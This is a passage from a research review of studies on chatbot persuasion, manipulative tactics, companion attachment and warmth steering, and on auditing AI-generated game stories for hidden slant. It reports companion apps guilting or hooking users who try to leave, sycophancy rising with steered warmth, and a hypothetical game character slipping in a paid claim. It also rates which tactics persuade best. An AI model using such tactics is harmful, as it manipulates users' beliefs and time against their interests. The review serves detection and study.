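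Afterwards, people in the policy studies could sign a petition and give some of their bonus, which was $3 in the US, to a non-profit group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a further bonus on their choice and ask to see a financial adviser. In the health studies, they could trade part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement and ask to see a health adviser. People learned only at the end that the groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

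The chatbot did best in finance, where under both instructions it changed more opinions than the cards did and led more people to stake their bonus. On public policy, it also changed more opinions and won more signatures under both instructions, but it did not detectably increase donations. It did worst in health. When given only a goal, it strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did, though when explicitly told to steer people, it reversed more preferences than either the cards or the goal alone.

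The weak result on health could reflect the model's safety training. People found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable there than on the other subjects. The cards may also have been better on health. They contained invented reviews from members of a focus group, which Akbulut and colleagues suspect people found more appealing than the summaries of analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Such reviews are the closest thing to stories in these studies, and they compared well with a chatbot. But the subject changed along with the style of the cards, so the reviews may not explain the result.

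Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. A studio that tested its innkeeper only on American players could easily misjudge his effect elsewhere.

The most important finding for detecting manipulation is that more frequent manipulation (propensity) doesn't necessarily mean more influence (efficacy). In the policy conversations, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative moves, yet the two versions did not differ detectably in how many people they persuaded. Explicit steering did have more influence on one measure in finance and another in health, but the researchers counted manipulative moves only in the policy conversations, so they can't link those advantages to particular moves.

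People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned outsiders or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. Guilt could still be effective, because the model may use it mostly when someone is already resisting. To find out whether a tactic works, researchers would have to randomize when the model uses it.

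When Shen and colleagues ran existing automated tests for deception and manipulation on their transcripts, they similarly found that almost none of the scores were related to how far people's beliefs moved. The one exception, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the shift.

They then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the first rating. Predicted and actual shifts correlated at about 0.4, which looks much better, partly because the first rating alone helps predict the shift. People who give an unusually high first rating tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, whatever the chatbot writes. A fair test would measure how much the conversation adds to a prediction from the first rating alone.

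### Facts as the strongest lever

The amount of information in a conversation may predict who changes their mind better than manipulative moves do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Chatbots argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. A chatbot that argues one side of an issue for that long makes its aim fairly plain, so these experiments are better evidence about open persuasion than about covert steering.

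The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions. Chatbots given a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points compared with people who had no such conversation. Those told to provide lots of facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points. None of the other instructions beat the basic one by more than 1.37 points, and some did worse, including an instruction to draw out the person's own views at length before arguing.

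One of the eight instructions was to use storytelling, which meant sharing personal experiences and building a compelling narrative. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, lists storytelling among the less effective strategies in this line of research.

The instruction to use facts increased persuasion most in the models that responded by adding the most claims. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under that instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. Each additional claim was associated with an average of 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across the instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the interval is wide (0.05 to 0.99) because there were so few instructions to compare. Across all the experimental conditions, which included different models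 and kinds of training, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion.

The number of claims seems to matter more for persuasion than their accuracy. When that model was instructed to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Telling another model to make up information, however, produced no detectable gain in persuasion.

Hause Lin and colleagues published a companion study in *Nature* the same month, based on conversations with voters in the US, Canada and Poland. They too found that chatbots persuaded people mainly with relevant facts and evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that limiting how much the AI could write brought it down to the level of expert human persuaders. This supports the idea that volume matters, though a shorter reply has less of everything, including flattery and anecdotes.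 The number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did best.

In the UK experiments, personal information about the user added only 0.43 points, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' result. Neither team tested anything like an innkeeper who asks about a player's sick mother, and knowing a player's current worries is different from knowing her age and personality.

People who disagreed with the chatbot at the start moved 15.2 points, compared with an average of 9.4. This gives some general support to the idea that people with more room to move will move more. In one follow-up, 36% to 42% of the original effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, so open argument can also have lasting effects.

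### A model posing as a partisan

A character might persuade people because they think it belongs to their group. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* by having 4,955 Americans read short messages about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations. GPT-4 wrote some in the language of Democrats or Republicans and others without playing a role. Political consultants wrote the rest.

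GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive when it played a supporter of the reader's party than when it wrote without a role. Messages written in that role were about 1.2 points more persuasive when they argued for a position and 1.3 points less persuasive when they argued against one, but chance could explain both differences. With or without a role, GPT-4 was roughly as persuasive as the consultants, and sometimes more so.

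Although the model was playing a part, the experiment provides little evidence about characters in fiction. Readers saw single messages, couldn't reply, and weren't knowingly taking part in a pretence. They correctly identified the party the model was pretending to support only 46% of the time, and group loyalty can't help a speaker whom people don't recognise as a member. Someone playing a game knows from the first line that she is talking to, say, an innkeeper, and may come to know him well.

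### Facts or lowered resistance

If chatbots persuade mainly by giving facts, fiction seems a weak way to change minds. An innkeeper in a game who recited 25 findings about fevers in nine minutes would bore the player and sound out of character. Much of what he does say is about invented people and places. On this view, the remedy seller would do better to pay for an ordinary health chatbot than to use the game.

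However, these experiments could not have shown the main advantage that psychologists claim for fiction, which is that people raise fewer objections to a story. Chatbots instructed to use storytelling added anecdotes to a political argument, though they had no personal experiences to share, and nobody was playing a game or following a plot. Even if such anecdotes persuade poorly, a story that people enjoy for its own sake might persuade better.

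The experiments also guaranteed the chatbots an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people outside a survey would sit through long, fact-heavy conversations about politics. But a player may spend hours with the innkeeper because she likes the game. If he made one claim an evening, he would make 25 in less than a month. It isn't known whether claims spread out like this have a cumulative effect, as claims in a single conversation seem to.

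People who disagreed with the political chatbots changed their views more than average, which is some evidence that resistance to persuasion is less of an obstacle than theories of fiction assume. But these people had agreed to take part and were willing to hear the other side. Someone who would refuse to talk to a political chatbot might still listen to a fictional character, such as an innkeeper in a game.

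The two explanations are also compatible, since facts could persuade people while the story keeps them from arguing with those facts. Appel and Richter's readers picked up false information from characters' passing remarks, so fiction can convey factual claims. Nobody has measured whether the same claim has more or less effect when it comes from a character than from an assistant.

An experiment with six groups could settle this by varying the speaker and the material separately. The speaker would be either a plain assistant or an innkeeper in a short game, both run by the same model. In each group, the speaker would make a series of checkable claims, tell an anecdote that implies the same conclusion with hardly any claims, or talk about something unrelated.

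Every participant would discuss two harmless topics, one on which they have no opinion and one with a conclusion they would rather not accept, such as that using their phone in bed keeps them awake. They would rate their beliefs beforehand, straight afterwards and a month later, and list any objections that occurred to them during the conversation.

If persuasion depends mostly on facts, the claims should persuade people more than the anecdote does, whichever speaker delivers them, and the innkeeper should have no advantage over the assistant. If role-play lowers people's resistance, the innkeeper should do better than the assistant mainly on the unwelcome topic, and people should list fewer objections to what he told them. If people instead discount whatever they hear in a game, the claims should have less effect when the innkeeper makes them than when the assistant does.

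The researchers would need about 800 people per group, or 4,800 in total, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the speakers in the claims' effect. That is less than half the number in Akbulut and colleagues' studies. A follow-up could let people stop whenever they liked, to test whether they spend so much longer with the innkeeper that the total effect is larger even if each claim has less effect.

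## Trials and surveys of attachment to chatbots and virtual characters

Most experiments with persuasive chatbots last minutes, and the participants have never talked to the chatbot before. A player who visits the same virtual innkeeper every night for a month may come to feel close to him, which could make his stories more or less convincing. Since 2025, several trials have had people talk to a companion-like chatbot for three or four weeks, and one study has followed users for a year. These studies mostly measure how attached people become and how they feel, and only occasionally what they believe.

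### How researchers measure attachment

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that users of companion chatbots show four signs of attachment: they try to stay close to the chatbot, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw confidence from it to do other things. The signs come from a theory that first described infants and their parents, and the evidence for the fourth is the thinnest.

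Trials measure these signs with survey questions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured what they call separation distress by asking people each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. For reliance, they asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice. For self-disclosure, they asked how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) also use measures from addiction research, such as unpleasant feelings when the activity stops.

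People can easily exaggerate their answers to such questions, so Kirk and colleagues also tested whether participants would give up some free time to say goodbye to their AI. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and that they could either say goodbye or finish immediately. The pay was the same either way.

Attachment differs from enjoyment. Addiction researchers separate "liking" an experience from "wanting" more of it, because people can keep wanting something they like less and less. A player might be bored by the innkeeper's gossip after a month and still feel uneasy about skipping the inn. Attachment also differs from agreement, but the question about acting on the AI's advice mixes the two, because taking advice is already a form of influence.

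### Four weeks with a warm or cold model

Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, used a steering vector to try to vary a chatbot's warmth as precisely as a drug trial varies a dose. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's replies towards a trait. If *h* is the activations and *v* is the vector, the layer passes on *h* + λ*v* instead of *h*. The multiplier λ is the dose. When λ is zero, the model behaves normally. A positive λ makes it seek a relationship with the user, and a negative λ makes it avoid one.

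The researchers found *v* using pairs of replies to the same message. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, for example through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience or interest in the user, and the other was distant. They trained *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the distant ones less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. The model was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and the trials used five doses of *v* from −1 to +1.

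Written instructions could also make a chatbot warm, but users can override them. When simulated users asked partway through a conversation for the chatbot to act like a close friend or like a tool, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a randomly assigned version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either their own emotional lives or UK policy, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

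The table shows how much higher people rated each item, on scales from 0 to 100, after talking to the warm versions than after talking to the cold ones.

| Outcome in the four-week trial | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| Separation distress | 6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 |
| Reliance | 2.7 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | 2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
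| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 |
| How helpful the AI was | 0.2 (not significant) |
| AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 |

People became more attached to the warm versions of the model over the month, even as they enjoyed them less. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell slightly with each session, while people gradually came to like the cold ones more. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week for all versions, and somewhat faster for the warm ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model. They also felt less understood as the weeks went by.

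Attachment was highest at a dose of +0.5. The warmest version put some people off, perhaps because a machine that claims a rich emotional life seems false. A studio that wanted players to grow fond of an innkeeper would therefore have little reason to make him as warm as possible. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimate that the typical 2025 model corresponds to a dose of about 0.28.

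The model's memory had little effect on attachment, although people easily noticed when it remembered them. Even the warm versions without memory seemed more personalised than the cold ones. In a game, an innkeeper who asks warmly about a player's family might give much the same impression whether or not he remembers that her mother is in hospital.

At the end, 44% of people chose to say goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% did so then. But people with the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often, and 15.8% of them felt worse as a result, so the choice may reflect politeness or a wish for a friendlier ending as well as affection.

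Kirk and colleagues also found that wanting grew while liking fell in 23% of participants, and they estimate that warm models produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them. They call the pattern a sign of dependency, which seems too strong. They classified people by the direction of their trends and not the size, so the group would include someone who found the chats a little duller each week and was slightly sad when the study ended.

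The warm versions did not improve wellbeing. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small effect. For social health it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. People who discussed their emotions ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse in emotional health than those who discussed policy. Everyone compared here used some version of the chatbot, so the results don't show how a month with a chatbot compares with a month without one.

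### Changed beliefs about AI consciousness

After four weeks in the trial, participants answered questions about whether AI assistants are actually conscious, feel emotions, know that they exist, feel hurt by insults and feel pleased by thanks. Those who had talked to the warm versions scored 4.93 points higher on a 0–100 scale than those who had talked to the cold ones. They also scored 11 points higher on whether AI *seems* conscious. Most participants still believed AI is not conscious.

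The warm model in the trial played a character of sorts, with feelings and a past, although the trial had no story or game. The assigned conversations were about people's own lives or public policy, yet people came away with different views of what AI is. If a game character such as an innkeeper can have a similar effect, players might change their minds about a subject that nobody in the game argues about.

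Kirk and colleagues asked about AI consciousness only at the end, so the gap between the warm-model and cold-model groups could have arisen because warm models raised belief in it, cold models lowered it, or both. In the single-session trial, the gap was 0.88 points and not significant, which they take as a sign that the shift requires repeated contact. But participants in that trial answered about a month after their only conversation, so an immediate shift could have faded by then.

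The pattern across doses also suggests that attachment was not the cause. Attachment peaked at the moderate dose, whereas belief in AI consciousness rose roughly in proportion to the dose. If attachment had caused this belief, the strongest dose should have raised it less than the moderate dose did. A simpler explanation is that a warmer model displayed more emotion and claimed more experiences, and people took some of this as evidence, whether or not they were attached to it.

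### Replika, word games and ChatGPT

In a smaller American trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games that involved no AI, such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished.

The two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Large effects on social life over three weeks are therefore unlikely, but the trial cannot rule out the small effects that Kirk and colleagues'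 trial could have detected.

Guingrich and Graziano place more emphasis on differences among the Replika users. Users who wanted company more at the start later saw the chatbot as more humanlike (correlation 0.40), and users who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships (0.52). In their mediation analysis, wanting company predicted seeing the chatbot as humanlike (0.54), which in turn predicted the reported effect on relationships (0.30), giving an indirect effect of 0.16.

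The researchers did not assign people to want company or to see Replika as humanlike, so this chain may not be causal. In the word-game group, some players attributed humanlike qualities even to the games, and they too reported larger effects on their relationships (0.33). Part of the correlation may therefore come from people who give high ratings to everything. Seeing Replika as humanlike had no detectable link with scores on a separate scale of social health.

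In the third trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI in 2025 asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and emotional dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness, which broadly agrees with the small negative effect of emotional conversations in the British trial.

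The two trials agree less about dependence. In the British trial, emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with conversations about policy. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, personal conversations tended to reduce emotional dependence compared with freely chosen ones. The trials used different comparison groups and measured different things. The British trial measured wanting to discuss problems with a chatbot, which is milder than depending on it emotionally.

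The most widely reported finding of the ChatGPT trial was that people who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and the topic. Participants chose how long to chat, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used ChatGPT more.

### Who chooses a companion

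That problem is worse in surveys of people who sought out a companion themselves. The longest study so far, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it most intensively at the start tended to still use it intensively. They also used chatbots more for companionship and told them more about themselves. A quarter of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI.

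People who kept up intensive use had slightly lower wellbeing at the second survey, taking their earlier wellbeing into account. Heavier use also went with less time spent with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link. The estimated indirect effect was −0.03 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that companions displace human contact.

However, the order of events is unclear because the later measures of chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all come from the same survey. A user who moved to a new city and lost touch with her friends during the year would have reported more chatting, less company and lower wellbeing, even if the chatbot had done her no harm. Adjusting for wellbeing a year earlier doesn't solve this. The 743 people who didn't return may also differ from those who did.

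In the Replika trial, wanting someone to talk to predicted who saw the chatbot as humanlike, but loneliness at the start did not. Lonely people don't always want to talk to someone, and sociable people sometimes do. Studies that adjust only for loneliness may therefore miss part of the difference between people who take up companion chatbots and people who don't.

Hwang and colleagues found another sign that attachment depends partly on the user. They surveyed 303 companion users and had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, participants' views of the chatbot had begun to resemble their views of their own companions. The study had no comparison group of people without companions, so it can't show whether some users respond this way to any chatbot or learned to do so from their companions. In either case, an audit that examines only the character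 will miss the user's contribution.

Using AI for companionship is common enough for small effects to matter. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, matched to the UK population on age, gender and race, 33% had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these users had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one every day. A third of the teenagers had chosen to talk to an AI companion instead of a person about something serious.

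In a survey of 467 people who used AI for social purposes, some had deep companionship with the AI without thinking that it could feel anything (Sahandi and Banks, 2026, *Self-Expansion Through AI*). Sahandi and Banks sorted the respondents into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those who had an intimate bond with it. People in the closer groups felt more cared for and connected, but the groups differed little in general loneliness. Users could also value the AI as a tool and as a companion at once. The survey took place at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether people move from one group to another.

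### Attachment to game characters and other virtual figures

Researchers measured bonds with characters and media figures long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In 1985 Alan Rubin, Elizabeth Perse and Robert Powell published a questionnaire about parasocial interaction with television newscasters, which asked, for example, whether viewers missed their favourite newscaster during holidays. They found no direct link between this bond and loneliness. After the last episode of *Friends* in 2004, Keren Eyal and Jonathan Cohen surveyed 279 students about losing their favourite character. Students with stronger bonds were more upset, as were lonelier students. Loneliness may therefore affect how people react to losing a character more than whether they form a bond.

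Researchers needed different questions for games because players act as well as watch. In 2008, Melissa Lewis, René Weber and Nicholas Bowman published a scale for attachment to one's own role-playing character. It covers friendship and identification with the character, willingness to treat the game world as real, and feelings of control and responsibility. People with higher scores enjoyed their games more and spent more time on them. In 2015, Jaime Banks, who later worked on the study of five groups of AI users, described four ways players can relate to an avatar: as an object, as themselves, as a blend of themselves and someone else, or as a separate being.

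This scheme only partly fits an innkeeper, because the player does not control him and is unlikely to see him as herself. Any attachment she forms is to a separate being. Julia Bopp and colleagues included such attachments when they asked 213 players about characters they had cared for. They identified seven forms of attachment, including admiration for a role model, concern for a character's welfare and pleasure in a character who is useful in a fight. These forms could affect beliefs quite differently. A player might adopt the opinions of a character she admires, but a character's skill in a fight gives her no particular reason to trust what he says about medicine.

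AI companions seem to inspire stronger feelings than game characters, at least among their own users. In a study that De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of a favourite game character, app, brand or car, and only the loss of a pet ranked higher. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests that they meant grief rather than annoyance at losing a service. But these people had chosen Replika, and some may never have cared much about a game. Devoted players of a long role-playing game might rank the two the other way round. A game character run by a language model could inspire both kinds of attachment, because it can converse like a companion and also belong to a world in which the player has spent hundreds of hours.

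Most research on attachment to game characters looks at enjoyment, identity or time spent playing. It offers good ways to measure how much a player cares about a character, but little evidence on whether the player believes what the character says.

### Goodbyes that keep people talking

A character can also use an apparent relationship to delay a user who wants to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and looked for tactics such as making the user feel guilty, hinting that the user would miss something, and refusing to let the user go.

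PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, used none. The most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, accounted for about a third of the cases.

These rates measure how often the behaviour occurred and are not evidence that anyone planned it. A polite host might also say "You're leaving already?" On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and a user who chose a jealous boyfriend character may have wanted him to complain when they left.

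In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly chose how Jessie replied, and people could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read similar exchanges from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
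|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| The character grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| The character complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| The character begs the user not to go | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

According to the paper's abstract, such replies increased engagement by "up to 14×". On average, the most effective reply drew nearly 16 times as many messages as the neutral goodbye but only about 6 times as much time, an increase of less than a minute and a half. The promise of one more thing gave people an obvious reason to write back, while the neutral goodbye closed the conversation. Comparing the promise with a friendly question, which also invites an answer, would show how much of the effect came from the promise itself.

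Curiosity explained much of the effect of the promise, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither. Many people stayed out of politeness. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, people repeated that they wanted to leave in three quarters of them.

These effects did not require attachment. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. De Freitas predicts that guilt will work better on people with a strong bond, because a character in apparent distress makes them want to look after it. The experiments so far give this little support, because the pleading reply kept people for the shortest time of the five and guilt did not explain why they stayed. However, the participants had only just met Jessie, so the prediction still needs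 to be tested on long-term users.

The most effective reply, in which the character withholds a secret, also annoyed people least. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more likely to quit the app or criticise it to others. User complaints would therefore miss this tactic, though they would reveal a character who grabs the user's arm.

These experiments measured time, not belief, but the same hook could be used to deliver a claim. If the innkeeper mentions, just as the player is leaving, that he has heard something about the healers' guild, she will probably ask him what it is. He can then give the remedy seller's message as the answer to her question. Storytellers often end chapters with this kind of hook, but a printed book cannot time it to the moment when the reader is about to stop reading.

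### Whether people adopt the views of characters they like

A player who is attached to a virtual character, such as an innkeeper, hears more of what the character says because she keeps coming back. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether she also finds each claim more convincing.

An early test suggests that people can bond with a virtual character without changing their behaviour. In 2005 Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard reported on 101 people who had used an exercise programme for a month, many of them with an animated adviser called Laura. One version of Laura made small talk, showed empathy and referred to earlier conversations, while a plainer version only gave the same advice. People liked and trusted the friendlier Laura more and were keener to continue with her, but they did not exercise detectably more than people with the plainer version. Exercise is much harder to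 change than an opinion, so this is only indirect evidence about belief.

*Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, reports limited direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as humanlike makes people more open to its claims. It cites a study of general-knowledge questions in which people's belief shifts depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on how conscious they thought it was. Feeling close to a character is also different from thinking it conscious, as the survey by Sahandi and Banks showed. If belief depends on perceived competence, the player might believe the innkeeper about the roads but not about fevers, however fond of him she is.

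Kirk and colleagues collected data on the model's influence but left the analysis for a separate paper. Each week, participants discussed a moral dilemma with the model, and also whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. In the policy conversations, the model argued for a proposal, and participants rated their support before and after. Comparing the warm and cold versions of the model would show whether warmth increases persuasion, and whether any advantage grows over four weeks as attachment does.

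Even if the warm versions had a clear advantage, it would be hard to tell whether attachment or the model's behaviour caused it, because steering the model towards relationships also made it more sycophantic. Its score on a test of telling users what they want to hear rose from 37% to 89% across a range of doses slightly wider than the one in the trials. A warm companion may therefore move towards the user's views more often than the user moves towards its own. Someone who already distrusts doctors could become more certain after a month of sympathetic agreement, and a study that measures only movement towards the character's position might miss this influence.

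Researchers could isolate the effect of attachment by having everyone talk to the same warm character for four weeks and then presenting one new claim in identical words. Half the participants would get the claim from the familiar character, and half from a new one with the same manner and apparent expertise. If attachment makes claims more convincing, people should believe the familiar character more, especially those who had reported the most separation distress. The claim would have to come early in the first meeting with the new character, because after only about three weekly chats, Hwang and colleagues' participants started seeing a generic chatbot much as they saw their own companions.

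## Detecting influence by testing the system

Investigators can test a game for slant without access to its players. They can play through a scene, such as a conversation with an innkeeper, or have software do it thousands of times, and record what the character says. One session reveals little, because a greedy healer is an ordinary character in a fantasy story. Investigators need to compare how often healers turn out greedy with how often they would in a game without a slant. This measures the system's propensity to produce slanted content, but finding out whether anyone's beliefs change still takes experiments with people.

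### Matched prompts

A matched-prompt audit compares the stories a system generates from requests that differ in one respect. For example, two test players might use the same opening lines and take the same quests, but one mentions that her mother is in hospital and the other that her mother is at the seaside. If the innkeeper disparages healers more often to the player whose mother is in hospital, the system is responding to that detail.

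It is hard to change only one thing in a prompt. If an investigator replaces the healers with carpenters, fewer characters will die because carpenters have no patients. A better test keeps the plot and swaps the characters' advice. In half of the prompts, a healer recommends rest for a child's fever and a herbalist recommends a strong potion. In the other half, the healer recommends the potion and the herbalist recommends rest. The results then show whether the model favours a profession or a treatment.

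In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) used this method on a large scale. They asked 16 models for a bedtime story for a daughter or a son, varying the storyteller (12 roles, such as grandmother) and the family's country of origin (35 countries). They planned five stories for each combination, or 67,200 in total, and 62,873 were usable. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency, such as acting and achieving, and 6.7% fewer about warmth and connection. In all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, the balance between the two leaned more towards agency in stories for sons.

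Audits should also include a prompt that leaves out the attribute being tested. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) asked for stories on everyday topics such as online banking for "an older adult", "a younger adult" or "a person". When the prompt gave no age, the median protagonist was 30, and only 6% were between 40 and 59. Comparing only the older and younger versions would not have shown how few protagonists were middle-aged.

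Small additions to a prompt can change the result of a test. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, a 2025 study of about 150,000 children's stories, found less gender bias when the prompt included stereotyped traits than when it was neutral. An audit that uses only short, plain prompts may therefore misjudge a game whose players type long, detailed messages.

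### Coding the stories

Next, coders answer the same questions about each story. For the fever stories, the questions might be who turns out to be right, who suffers in the end, and whether any character makes a claim that would also apply to real medicine. The coders shouldn't know which prompt a story came from.

When there are thousands of stories to label, a language model usually does most of the labeling, and people check a sample. In *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), a model answered 304 multiple-choice questions about each of 61,608 stories, which averaged about 4,750 words. On a sample of 240 answers, its agreement with people was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

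Muthukumarana and colleagues had much less success with a model as judge. The model's agreement with people was only 0.18 to 0.36 when it compared pairs of stories for qualities such as warmth or problem-solving. Answering specific questions with fixed answers is probably easier for a model than judging what a story emphasises, though the two studies also used different models and stories. Word counts were also unreliable, correlating with human judgments at 0.67 for warmth and connection but only 0.25 for agency and 0.04 for ability. In the fever stories, a word count could easily miss that a polite, kind healer is always wrong.

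StoryScope also found that narrators explained the theme in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones, so the moral of an AI story is often easy to find. But AI stories referred to specific real texts and authors about half as often (24% against 47%) and tended not to name real brands or places. A coder who searches for the names of real hospitals or drugs will therefore miss most of what matters, such as a general remark that fevers pass without treatment.

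### How many stories an audit needs

Suppose healers are the villains in 50% of stories from a neutral version of the game, and an investigator wants to be able to detect a rate of 55% in the real one. The usual formula for the number of stories in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 stories per group. If the gap is 2.5 points instead of 5, each group needs about 6,260 stories.

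Coding errors make the gap look smaller. If the coder mislabels one villain in ten in either direction, true rates of 50% and 55% will appear as 50% and 54%, and the investigator will need about 2,440 stories per group. That many stories should be affordable, since Russell and colleagues generated and coded more than 51,000 much longer AI stories for about $4,400.

The formula also assumes that the stories are independent, but models often repeat themselves. In Sojib and colleagues' audit, Google's Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur. Older protagonists solved the main problem themselves in 46% of stories and younger ones in 57%. This 11-point gap would have been statistically significant if the 198 stories in each age group had been independent. It was not significant in the researchers' own test, which kept the three stories from each prompt together because they were likely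 to be similar.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) found that stories from ten models resembled each other more than human stories did. Making the models' word choices more random or telling them what to avoid did not make the stories much more varied. An investigator therefore learns more from 500 different prompts with three stories each than from three prompts with 500 stories each.

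Audits can also repeat the mistake of the violent games research, in which researchers had too many outcomes to choose from. If an audit codes 20 unrelated outcomes and the game has no slant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Investigators who test several outcomes can correct for the number of tests, as Muthukumarana and colleagues did.

### What to compare the stories with

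An investigator needs a comparison to interpret a rate of 55%. Testing the game again without a suspicious instruction shows what effect that instruction has. Testing other models shows whether this one is unusual, and a comparison with human fiction shows whether the model's output differs from what people already read.

*Neutrality Bites* (Muthukumarana and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI-generated animal stories, describes earlier work by Li Lucy and David Bamman, who found that GPT-3's stories described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and linked masculine characters with power. Many human-written novels do the same. A model whose stories match human ones adds no new slant, but it may still pass on an old one to millions of readers. The audit had no human-written bedtime stories for comparison, so it can't show whether models exaggerate the stereotypes in human stories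 or just repeat them.

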